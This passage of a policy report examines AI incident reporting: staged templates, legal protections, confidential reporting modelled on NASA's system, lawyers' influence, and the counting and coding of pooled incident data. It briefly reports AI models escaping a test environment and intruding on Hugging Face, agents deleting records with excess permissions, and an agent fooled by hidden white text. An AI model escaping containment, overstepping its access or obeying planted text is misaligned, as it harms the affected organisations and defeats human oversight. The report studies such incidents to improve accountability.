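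DORA makes a similar design compulsory in the EU. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that financial firms must use standardised templates. Firms use the same template at all three reporting stages and must complete more of its fields at each one.

- The initial notification covers what happened, how the firm discovered it, why it counts as major and whether it began at a supplier.
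- The intermediate report adds the services and clients affected, the type of incident and any temporary measures.
- The final report adds the root causes, the permanent fix and the costs.

DORA's final report sorts root causes into malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human error and external events, with subcategories. If the two agents had belonged to banks, the report would probably have distinguished them within about a month, but it would not have recorded that only one of them needed the delete permission it had. DORA is a good model for when to ask questions, but someone still has to write the questions about AI.

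Harmonising reports was also easier for FIRE and DORA than it would be for a form shared across AI, data protection and cybersecurity law, because financial supervisors in different countries want broadly the same things. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that harmonisation will fail until governments know which decisions each report is meant to support, because those decisions should determine the fields and deadlines. He cites the US government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites, with only three of 22 agencies accepting another agency's form.

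His argument suggests that a field belongs in the common core if several authorities would act on it, as they would on the number of people affected. If only an AI specialist would act on it, it belongs in an annex. The model's name and version should still be in the core, because any authority with a report on the same model could use them to find related cases.

For the hotel group, a core with an AI annex could work like this.

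1. On the first day, an employee completes the common core. One question is whether an AI system took or recommended an action that contributed to the incident.
2. Her "yes" opens the annex, which contains the three added questions and a list of the agent's tools. She can answer "unknown".
3. She confirms that the company has stopped any automatic deletion of the agent's logs, and states who holds them and until when.
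4. The vendor that built the agent completes the parts that she cannot, under the same incident number.
5. The final report replaces her early answers, explains the causes and attaches the redacted part of the log that shows the white text.
6. An authority that decides to investigate asks for the complete logs.

The third step has a precedent. In 2025, CISA agreed to ask organisations whether they had current and historical logs of certain network activity that they could share, without requiring them to send the logs. The later draft's table of contents no longer lists a section on logging, so CISA may have dropped the idea. That would be a pity, because the question takes a minute to answer and may prompt a company to save its logs.

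The fourth step matters because the hotel group may not know which model its vendor uses. CISA's draft already lets an authorised third party, such as a law firm or a security company, report on an organisation's behalf. Sidhu and colleagues would let the reporter answer the system questions separately for each system that contributed, which suits a failure involving several agents. A vendor may still refuse to help, since the reporting duty usually falls on its customer. Companies would need to agree on the vendor's help in their contracts before an incident.

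### What the annexes would cost

The time it takes to file an incident report is hard to estimate. In January 2025, CISA estimated that its proposed form would take 3 hours for a first report and 7.5 hours for an updated one, but its total of 52,000 hours for 26,000 first reports works out to 2 hours each. Pogorelec reports an estimate of 30 minutes, including the time to gather the information, for the form that CISA launched in November 2026. CISA had removed duplicate questions, but that hardly explains a drop of at least three-quarters. These figures are rough guesses, and any official estimate for an AI annex would deserve the same caution.

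Staged reporting moves work to the later reports, so CISA's higher estimate for updates matters. For an AI failure, most of that work would be preparing logs. An engineer who understands the failure might answer the three added questions in an hour, but extracting and redacting a week of logs from a busy agent could take days. It might be reasonable to require a small company to answer the questions and keep its logs, but to prepare extracts only if an authority asked for them.

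The logs also contain other people's private information. The hotel agent's log includes the names of thousands of guests and the letters they wrote. Sending it to five authorities would spread the same data that the hotel failed to protect. Redaction helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from anonymised data. Longer storage also adds risk, since a company that keeps every conversation for two years has more data to expose in the next breach. A short default storage period, with a duty to stop deletion as soon as staff suspect an incident, is better than keeping everything, although it will not preserve the logs of failures discovered late.

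Trade secrets are a further obstacle. System prompts, scaffolding and records of a model's reasoning can show competitors how a product works, and a developer will resist sending them to a portal that many officials can access. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators of severe incidents could examine the model on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. This protects the secrets, but it requires expert staff, whom regulators may lack, and other companies would have to rely on what the investigators publish.

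Stored evidence is also a security risk. An annex with the exact words that fooled the hotel's agent would show attackers how to fool every similar agent that still has the weakness. Leaving the full evidence with each company avoids creating one large target, but the company has the most to gain if that evidence goes missing. Its lawyers may also influence how much it writes down.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change is detectable. A company could also file a digital fingerprint of its logs with the first report. This is a short code computed from the log file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals practically nothing about the guests or the product and takes almost no effort to produce. An investigator who receives the logs a year later could recompute the code to check that the company had not edited them since its first report.

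## Whether people report, and how candidly

Investigators can see from logs that the furniture retailer's agent deleted 4,000 records, but they must rely on the people involved to tell them why someone gave it an administrator's account and whether a colleague had objected. Most research on what makes people willing to share such information comes from aviation, hospitals and one detailed study of how companies respond to cyberattacks.

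### Fair treatment and the fear of blame

The best-known theory comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), he argues that where accidents are rare, managers have to learn from incidents and near misses. An organisation that gathers and uses this knowledge has what he calls an informed culture, which he considers practically the same as a safe one. An informed culture needs a reporting culture, because much of the knowledge concerns people's own mistakes. A reporting culture needs a just culture, in which everyone understands which acts deserve punishment. In *Human error* (2000), he calls creating a just culture an essential early step.

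Reason also cites O'Leary and Chappell, who designed two successful aviation reporting systems. They say people are more likely to report if their identity stays confidential, if those who analyse the reports have no power to punish, if they get quick and useful feedback, and if reporting is easy. Shared intake clearly helps only with ease of reporting, and it can undermine the separation between analysts and enforcers.

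Reason rejects a "no blame" culture because some acts are reckless, and staff lose respect for the system when they see a colleague get away with them. He compares three technicians who each miss a crack in an aircraft. The first used a work stand and bright lights, as the airline required. The second walked underneath with a torch to save effort. The third did the same, but only because the stand was broken, there were no lights and the aircraft was about to leave. The second and third broke the same rule, but Reason holds the airline responsible for the third one's mistake.

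The substitution test, which Reason takes from Johnston, an airline training captain, is one way to tell such cases apart. Applying it means judging whether someone else with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If the retailer had no account with fewer permissions and the manager wanted the agent running by Friday, most engineers would have used the administrator's account. Punishing one of them would mainly teach the others not to report incidents.

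Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, doubts that a better definition can settle where the line lies. In his book *Just Culture*, he argues that who draws the line matters more, because a manager, a prosecutor and an engineer's colleagues may judge the same act differently. He would rather ask who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it. Who draws the line matters especially in shared intake, because an engineer at the bank might trust her manager to treat an honest mistake fairly but cannot know how a financial supervisor and a data protection authority would see it.

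### Why better teams can record more errors

In 1996, Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in hospitals, with results she had not expected. Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, describes the design. She studied eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Meanwhile, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error figures nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

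Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days and rose with the staff's ratings of the nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the units ranked in the same order on both) and of the unit's performance (0.76). The independent ranking of openness also matched the error rates closely, with one exception.

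Her explanation is that the better units hid fewer errors. The strongest support comes from comparing errors by how investigators found them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also turned up in the charts, which depend less on nurses speaking up, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from one of the more punitive units, who said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old".

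Eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. Her data show why a regulator should not rank companies by their number of reports, though they don't show that open units were safer. If one AI developer reports forty near misses and another reports two, the second developer's staff may be afraid to speak.

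Most errors can go unreported. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in which independent reviewers found about a thousand medication errors for every one that staff had reported. At that ratio, a large change in willingness to report would still leave most errors unrecorded, but it would completely change the apparent trend in errors.

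### How NASA handles a pilot's report

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the usual model for confidential reporting, began with a failure to share information. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

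The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to create such a system. But it recognised that its enforcement role would make people distrust the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the private pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to each report.

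1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report, with her name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that could fix it.
4. They combine reports on the same event into one record and choose which reports need a full analysis.
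5. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
6. NASA removes the identifying details, returns the strip to the reporter as proof that she filed a report, and destroys the original.
7. After a final check, a fully analysed report goes into a public database.

A pilot may not know which details matter, and no form can solve that problem. In the fifth step, an experienced colleague can phone the pilot and ask, which would be impossible if reports were submitted anonymously. NASA therefore keeps the reporter's identity only until the analysis is finished.

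The returned strip matters because the reporter may need it later. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she sent her report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

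This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which general assurances of confidentiality do not. The bargain is also acceptable to the public because it excludes accidents and deliberate violations.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, but some recipients do act. After reports that a closed area at Los Angeles airport was confusing, the airport agreed to enlarge the painted cross marking the closure and move the cross closer to the runway. People who report can see results like this, and NASA also publishes instructive reports in a monthly newsletter, whereas some hospital staff complain that they hear nothing back.

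The system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million since 1976. NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Finding the hazards that warrant an alert takes a permanent staff of experts to read the reports.

These totals are a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 but only 65,656 in 2020, and NASA (2021) attributes the drop to fewer flights during the pandemic. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that in 2023 NASA welcomed a 52% increase over 2020 as a good sign. But the final total for 2023 was 106,087, slightly below 2019, so most of the increase probably reflects the return of normal traffic. The mix of reporters is also uneven. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports and mechanics only 3%, but this doesn't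 mean that maintenance causes only 3% of the problems.

Removing identities from reports would be harder in frontier AI than in aviation. NASA also removes company names, but a report can stay useful because many airlines fly the same types of aircraft. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and a model's name identifies its developer. To hide the company, an analyst would have to delete both names, which would remove the information that links the report to other failures of the same model. A neutral recipient for AI reports might do better to protect the employee who reports and accept that readers can identify the company.

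### What hospitals left out when they copied aviation

Many hospitals copied aviation's reporting forms. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in both fields, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care began collecting reports without doing enough of the work that should follow. Hospitals encouraged staff to report almost everything, and managers treated the number of reports as a measure of safety. In Macrae's view, a report is mainly a reason to investigate, so a few reports about new or surprising risks can be worth more than thousands about familiar ones.

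Surveys of clinicians also suggest that fear is only part of the problem. Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed doctors and nurses at hospitals in South Australia for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*. The most common barrier was a lack of feedback, which about 60% of each group mentioned. Respondents were most likely to report incidents with immediate effects, such as falls, and least likely to report near misses and harms that develop slowly, such as pressure sores. Reporting of AI failures could show the same bias. Staff will notice when an agent deletes a database, but if a credit-scoring model gradually becomes less accurate for one group of applicants, there is no obvious moment to file a report.

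Some people don't report an incident because they never think of it as one. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) distinguishes errors from "problems", meaning obstacles such as missing supplies that keep staff from doing their work. Nurses usually worked around such problems without telling anyone who could remove the cause. An office worker who corrects an AI agent's invoices every morning without reporting the mistakes is doing the same. She may be proud of catching them, and her employer may think the agent works well.

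England has since replaced the national system that collected millions of reports without clear evidence of safer care with Learn from Patient Safety Events, which took over fully in 2024. The NHS also introduced a framework under which hospitals choose incidents to investigate largely by how much they could learn from them, instead of investigating every incident above a set severity. These changes answer part of Macrae's criticism, but a better database and better-chosen cases still need trained investigators.

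### What lawyers keep out of writing

After a cyberattack, an outside lawyer often has the most influence over what the company puts in writing. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what these lawyers do, drawing on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. The researchers did not record the interviews because participants were uncomfortable with that, but at least two researchers attended each one, and they later sent participants a summary to check.

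The rules of US lawsuits help explain the lawyers' behaviour. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege shields confidential legal advice from these demands, and work-product immunity shields material prepared for expected litigation. If a company's lawyers hire the technical investigators, the company can argue that both rules cover the investigators' findings. Courts rejected such arguments in cases against the bank Capital One in 2020 and the shop chain Rutter's in 2021, and many lawyers concluded that it was safest not to have a report at all.

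None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When investigators did write a report, lawyers usually helped word it. One lawyer told investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable.

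Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, a plaintiff can point to the other six after the next attack. Some lawyers said that spoken advice was good enough and that written recommendations were often boilerplate meant to sell more services. Investigators replied that spoken advice gets garbled as people pass it on and is lost when staff leave. It also gives the company's own engineers nothing to show managers when asking for money to fix the problem.

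Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company had taken good precautions than when its security had been very poor. The reports are therefore biased toward well-protected companies, and an analyst who collected them would learn less about the companies that most needed to improve.

Regulators felt the effects as well. One law firm never gave them documents and answered their questions only by phone. Other lawyers' approach depended on the agency. One always cooperated with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, because his clients needed a good relationship with it. But many thought it was not worth complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency.

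These interviews show how lawyers limit documentation, but the researchers say their method cannot establish how common the practice is, and they did not interview companies' own general counsels. Much of the caution may be excessive, since most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. But the practice continues. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with technical investigators. Greenwald's *Cyber Breach Response* says that companies typically hire outside lawyers immediately, and those lawyers then hire the technical consultant.

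The study concerned cyberattacks in the US, where discovery is much broader than in most European countries. But lawyers would probably treat an AI failure that harmed customers the same way. They may even be stricter, because a company can blame the attacker for a cyberattack but often has nobody else to blame when its own agent misbehaves.

### Writing for the strictest reader

Suppose the bank reported its misdirected letters only to the national CSIRT, which could not fine it. An engineer might write, "Friday's update connected the agent to the wrong customer table, and we skipped the test that would have caught this." If the same text also went to the data protection authority, the bank's lawyers would probably change it to, "The agent accessed records outside its intended scope, and the investigation is continuing." The second version is also true, but it wouldn't help another bank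 because it leaves out the wrong table and the skipped test.

A company that files separate reports can be frank with one authority and guarded with another, but a shared report gives it an incentive to write everything for the strictest reader. The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that this already happens to some extent. One regulator complained that lawyers believed sharing with one branch of government meant sharing with all of them, which made it harder for agencies to collect information. A lawyer said some agencies, including the FTC, explicitly asked for anything a company had given to another government body. Shared intake would make this kind of sharing an official part of the system.

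Nobody appears to have measured the effect by comparing shared reports with separate ones. The effect could be small where authorities already exchange information or where the strictest authority would receive a report anyway, as the data protection authority would in the bank's case. One advantage of a shared report is that a company can't tell two authorities different stories.

The risk depends on what each authority receives, and the proposal for the EU's single-entry point leaves that to later technical specifications. One solution would be to send the basic facts to every authority and the causal analysis only to a team without enforcement powers. The financial supervisor would still learn at once that customers could not use their accounts, and it could investigate with its own powers. But this separation would frustrate an official who knows that a colleague in another agency has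 the answer, and a serious case would put pressure on the agencies to share the analysis anyway.

### What the law protects

CIRCIA offers companies the strongest protection of any of the main cyber and AI regimes. CISA may not release the reports under freedom of information law, and companies do not waive legal privilege by filing them. Plaintiffs cannot use a report, or any document the company created only to prepare it, in court. Federal, state and local authorities also may not punish a company based on information they obtained solely through its report to CISA.

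That last protection, from enforcement, is weakest when one report serves two regimes, which matters a great deal for shared intake. It does not apply to an authority that expressly accepts reports to CISA as fulfilling its own reporting requirement. If a company instead reports to another regulator and relies on CIRCIA's exception for substantially similar reports, that regulator has received the information under its own law and can normally use it.

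Schwarcz and colleagues also argue that CIRCIA gives lawyers little reason to allow a fuller investigation, because it protects what a company submits but plaintiffs can still demand the logs and technical findings behind it.

California's SB 53 does more to keep a report confidential than to protect the company that files it. Critical safety incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting provisions do not bar the state from using a report against the developer, and the Attorney General enforces the law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, which followed the company's own disclosures, will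 make other developers' lawyers more careful.

SB 53 also requires little detail. A report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A cautious lawyer could meet these requirements in one paragraph. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

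SB 53 also includes a form of shared reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The federal rule need not require a report to California, so the state could miss incidents it would otherwise have reviewed. The state must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information from 2027, and missing incidents would make that summary harder to interpret.

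EU cybersecurity and data protection laws give companies weaker assurances. Under NIS2, notifying an authority must not in itself increase a company's liability, but the authority can still act on what the notification reveals. Under GDPR, authorities consider whether a company reported a violation itself when they decide on a fine. Germany goes further by requiring authorities to get the company's consent before using a breach notification against it in proceedings over a fine. The AI Act requires authorities to keep business secrets confidential, but it has no restriction like Germany's on using serious incident reports against the companies that file them.

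The EU has a more generous rule for aviation. Regulation 376/2014 makes reports of some events compulsory and lets people report others voluntarily. Except in criminal cases, member states may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or an obvious and serious disregard of risk. Lawmakers could adapt this rule for AI incidents without granting a general amnesty, but they would have to decide what counts as inadvertent when a company knowingly releases a system with untested abilities.

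Schwarcz and colleagues propose a broader exchange, in which a new privilege would cover everything a company writes while responding to an incident, even after the company shares the documents with insurers or regulators. In return, the company would have to disclose standardised facts about the incident, and perhaps preserve logs and other evidence through a separate process that its lawyers don't control. For AI failures, this would let engineers speculate freely about causes while victims could still obtain the logs. Without these duties, the privilege would be hard to justify, because it would hide the best account of the failure from the people harmed by it.

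### What companies would rather not report

Protection can make an honest reporter more candid, but it won't persuade a company to volunteer information that would ruin it. This is the main argument against relying on voluntary confidential schemes for AI. A company would gladly report an attack it had stopped but leave out a dangerous ability it had noticed in a model before releasing it, so the records would mostly contain failures that don't embarrass anyone.

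NASA's ASRS suffers less from this problem because thousands of individuals can report independently. An airline that wanted to hide a near miss would have to silence both pilots, the cabin crew and the air traffic controller. ASRS also doesn't have to capture the worst events, because accident investigators handle those separately and don't depend on voluntary reports. A voluntary scheme for AI companies would lack both advantages if only their legal departments could file reports and nobody investigated the accidents.

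Before their CSET paper listing components for mandatory reports, Dixon and Frase proposed combining three kinds of reporting in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (CSET, 2024). Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and a citizen channel would accept reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Each would make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, if a lending model discriminates, the bank may be unaware of it and the developer may prefer not to find out, but rejected applicants can compare their results.

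Citizen reports have their own bias, since people can only report harm they notice and connect with an AI system. The hotel group's guests would never have guessed that an agent had erased their records. Someone also has to read the public's reports. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's, and an agency short of staff will probably read the developers' reports first.

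Employees are often the best source of information that a company prefers to hide, because they know about it before customers do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends clear protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours that shield outside researchers from legal action for testing models in good faith. It treats both as ways to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

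SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when those employees report certain dangers or violations of the law. Employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager who is able to act or another covered employee. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the concern. These updates are a sensible answer to a recurring complaint in the hospital studies that staff hear nothing after they report.

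The protection may not cover an engineer who builds products and has no responsibility for safety incidents, or a safety researcher who reports a near miss that broke no rule and could not plausibly have led to a catastrophe. General employment law may still help them, but neither is likely to consult a lawyer before deciding whether to mention a worrying test result.

In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But the directive protects people who report breaches of the law, and many instructive failures are not breaches. An employee who knows that her company's agent nearly deleted a hospital's records may have no violation to report.

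ASRS accepts reports from workers whether or not anyone broke a rule, and it rewards them for reporting quickly. An equivalent for AI would let an engineer tell a neutral body that she had given an agent too much access, get a call from an analyst who understands agents, and keep proof that she had reported in time. Her employer could still face penalties for any harm. She would need protection from her employer as well as the state, because software engineers have no equivalent of the licence that the FAA can suspend, and the punishment she fears most is losing her job.

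## What pooled reports have and have not shown

An engineer's frank account of a faulty update helps other companies only if someone collects it, compares it with similar accounts and acts on the result. ENISA has collected and compared reports on telecom outages since 2012. Operators report significant incidents to national authorities, which send ENISA a yearly summary on a common template. The template records the type of incident, the users and hours affected, one of four root causes, and more detailed technical causes. ENISA uses the same categories for trust services such as electronic signatures, so analysts can compare the two sectors.

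The 2024 figures below come from two 2025 reports by Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* and *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024*. A user hour is one user without service for one hour.

| Root cause | Telecom incidents | Telecom user hours lost | Trust-service incidents | Trust-service user hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 548 million | 28 | 42 million |
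| Human errors | 35 | 402 million | 10 | 4 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 605 million | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 184 million | 6 | 571 million |

System failures, such as hardware faults and software bugs, caused most of the incidents in both telecoms and trust services. But floods and storms caused the most lost hours in telecoms, and six attacks caused 92% of the hours lost in trust services. A regulator who counted only incidents would probably pay too little attention to attacks on signature providers.

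A common format also makes gaps easier to notice. The template has a category for near misses, but national authorities put only one of the 188 telecom incidents in it. Half of the 24 countries in the trust-service data reported no incidents. Those countries may have had no serious incidents, or providers may not have reported them. The fall from 63 trust-service incidents in 2023 to 44 in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because six more countries reported incidents in 2023 than in 2024.

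### One event in several records

ENISA's total for lost telecom hours rose from 841 million to 5,106 million in 2021. Malatras, Bafoutsou and colleagues (2022), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2021*, explain that three countries had each reported the same EU-wide failure of an internet-based communication service, but in different ways. Largely because of this one event, human error seemed to account for about 90% of the hours lost that year. All three countries had used the common template, but it did not prevent the duplication. An incident of that size was hard for ENISA to miss, but three reports of a small fault in an AI model could easily be mistaken for three separate faults.

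AI incident records have the same problem. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news coverage and uses language models to classify it. It has at least two records of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*.

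| | *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment* | *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing* |
|---|---|---|
| Why it counts as an incident | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm to property and to the "AI ecosystem" |
| Types of harm | Economic or property; reputational | The same, plus human or fundamental rights |
| Data | No customer data stolen | Data breaches |
| Developers of the models | OpenAI | OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic |

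An analyst counting disruptions of critical infrastructure would include the intrusion if she used the record that covers only OpenAI, but might leave it out if she used the record that covers three developers. The reverse would be true if she were counting harms to fundamental rights. She can't simply delete one record as a duplicate, because the broader one also covers other companies' models. She would have to split the broader record and link the part about Hugging Face to the narrower one.

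Duplicate records can create an apparent trend where there is little evidence of a real one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains that the monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an event can become a new record. The researchers searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching records from 2024 and 77 from 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that described no single event, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

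A better estimate of the trend combines OpenAI's published figures with data on chatbot use. By this estimate, harmful conversations in the US rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from about 60% to a third. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. It also requires usage figures, which incident reports don't contain because they cover failures and not ordinary use. Regulators who want to know whether AI agents are becoming safer would have to collect those figures separately.

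Software can help link reports on the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) tested ways to match new reports to known cases in the AI Incident Database, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. Matching on a report's title and description worked 15% to 25% better than matching on the title alone. When reports start from one notification, a common reference number would be a simpler and more reliable way to link them, but the EU's proposal does not include one.

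### Estimating how many reports are missing

Comparing official reports with an independent source can show roughly how many incidents are missing from both. Imagine that banks report 60 failures of AI agents to their supervisors in one year, while a consumer group collects 40 from customers' complaints. Twenty failures are on both lists. The supervisors' list contains half of the consumer group's cases (20 out of 40), so it probably contains about half of all cases. The estimated total is therefore:

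60 × 40 / 20 = 120

Together, the lists contain 80 different failures (60 + 40 − 20), which leaves about 40 on neither list.

Epidemiologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to correct counts of disease. It assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when the same company files both reports. A bank with good monitoring and cautious lawyers will probably notify both its financial supervisor and the data protection authority, while a bank that overlooks or hides a failure will notify neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 30 shared cases instead of 20, the estimated total would be 80, and only 10 failures would seem to be missing from both lists.

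Rules that excuse companies from reporting twice cause the opposite error. If a bank's DORA report replaces its AI Act report, the failure appears on only one list, which reduces the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too high. An analyst who misses that two records describe the same event will also overestimate the total.

The public AI databases are a poor check on each other because they draw largely on the same news coverage. The monitoring framework paper compared the AI Incident Database, which then had 1,460 incidents, with the OECD's monitor, which had 9,218. News reports favour sudden, dramatic failures with English-speaking victims, so both databases tend to miss failures such as a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes. Customer complaints or companies' own logs would be more useful for comparison with official reports, if they contain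 enough detail to match cases.

### When two people code the same report

To count causes, someone must first assign each report to a category, and careful people often disagree about which one. Say two analysts read 100 reports and decide whether the main fault lay in the AI system or in how people used it. They agree on 70, but some of that agreement is luck. If each analyst blames the system in 60% of cases, they would both do so by chance in 36% (0.6 × 0.6) and both blame the users in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Chance agreement is therefore 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

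kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.375 is only "fair" on the usual scale, which *SoK* (2026), a study of responses to cyber incidents, also cites.

In this example, both analysts would classify 60 reports as system faults, but they would agree on only 45. An engineer who wanted to study system faults would therefore get a different set of reports from each analyst.

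In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and measured agreement between coders on a random sample of 150. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had failed. By convention, only values above 0.80 support firm conclusions. The coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use.

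The study's most interesting finding is that harm to children occurred most often alongside misuse and failures in deployment or governance, and less often alongside defects in the model. Jiao and colleagues treat this as provisional, which is sensible because it depends on the weaker labels. If it holds, better content filters would prevent fewer incidents than many people expect.

The coders also gave each incident only one main failure, even if several contributed. In one case, a school's AI weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The coders recorded the main failure as one of reliability. But detectors often make such mistakes, and the greater danger was that nobody had to check the alert before armed police responded. The coders noted this as a contributing failure, and the totals leave out contributing failures.

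Coders can agree closely on average but still disagree about one category. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) reported an average alpha of 0.94, but only 0.43 for AI in recruitment. One coder had put automated dismissals in that category, while the other thought they belonged under the supervision of workers. A clearer definition would probably have prevented most of the disagreement.

Agreement can be much better when the categories are few and the coders know the systems. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes how engineers refined their rulebook on a pilot sample, then sorted 156 failures of live AI services into four broad causes. When they relabelled 31 of the incidents as a check, kappa was 0.89. Four categories are easier to apply than a long list, but they give engineers less information about what to repair.

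Definitions matter just as much when the reports come from regulators. In ENISA's telecom data for 2024, faulty software updates account for 183 million lost hours under "system failures" and 341 million under "human errors". The faulty update at the bank could go in either category. If national authorities changed how they sort updates, ENISA would see one cause rising and another falling even if operators made the same mistakes as before.

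Incident categories also become outdated. Over 13 years, 28% of the technical causes of malicious telecom incidents were classified as "other", and Naydenov and colleagues say the list needs updating. Sidhu and colleagues expect the same problem with AI, where a list of technologies drawn up a decade ago would put most of today's incidents under "other". Updating a list makes new incidents easier to classify but harder to compare with old ones.

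Simple mistakes add to the uncertainty. The telecom report gives 52 third-party failures for 2023 in one place and 38 in another, so the rise to 65 in 2024 is either 25% or 71%.

### What language models can do with free text

Language models can already code far more reports than a small team could read. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to identify what companies and others had done to repair the harm in 1,060 AI incidents. On 200 incidents that people had also coded, the model was right about the actions 87% of the time and about who was responsible 79% of the time. These percentages do not correct for chance, so they are higher than a kappa would be.

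*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, to suggest labels for the measures taken after incidents. With some manual review, the researchers assigned 23,994 labels to 6,893 records. They judged accuracy by whether they agreed among themselves that a label fitted. This is a weaker test than labelling the reports separately, because people who have seen a plausible answer are more likely to accept it.

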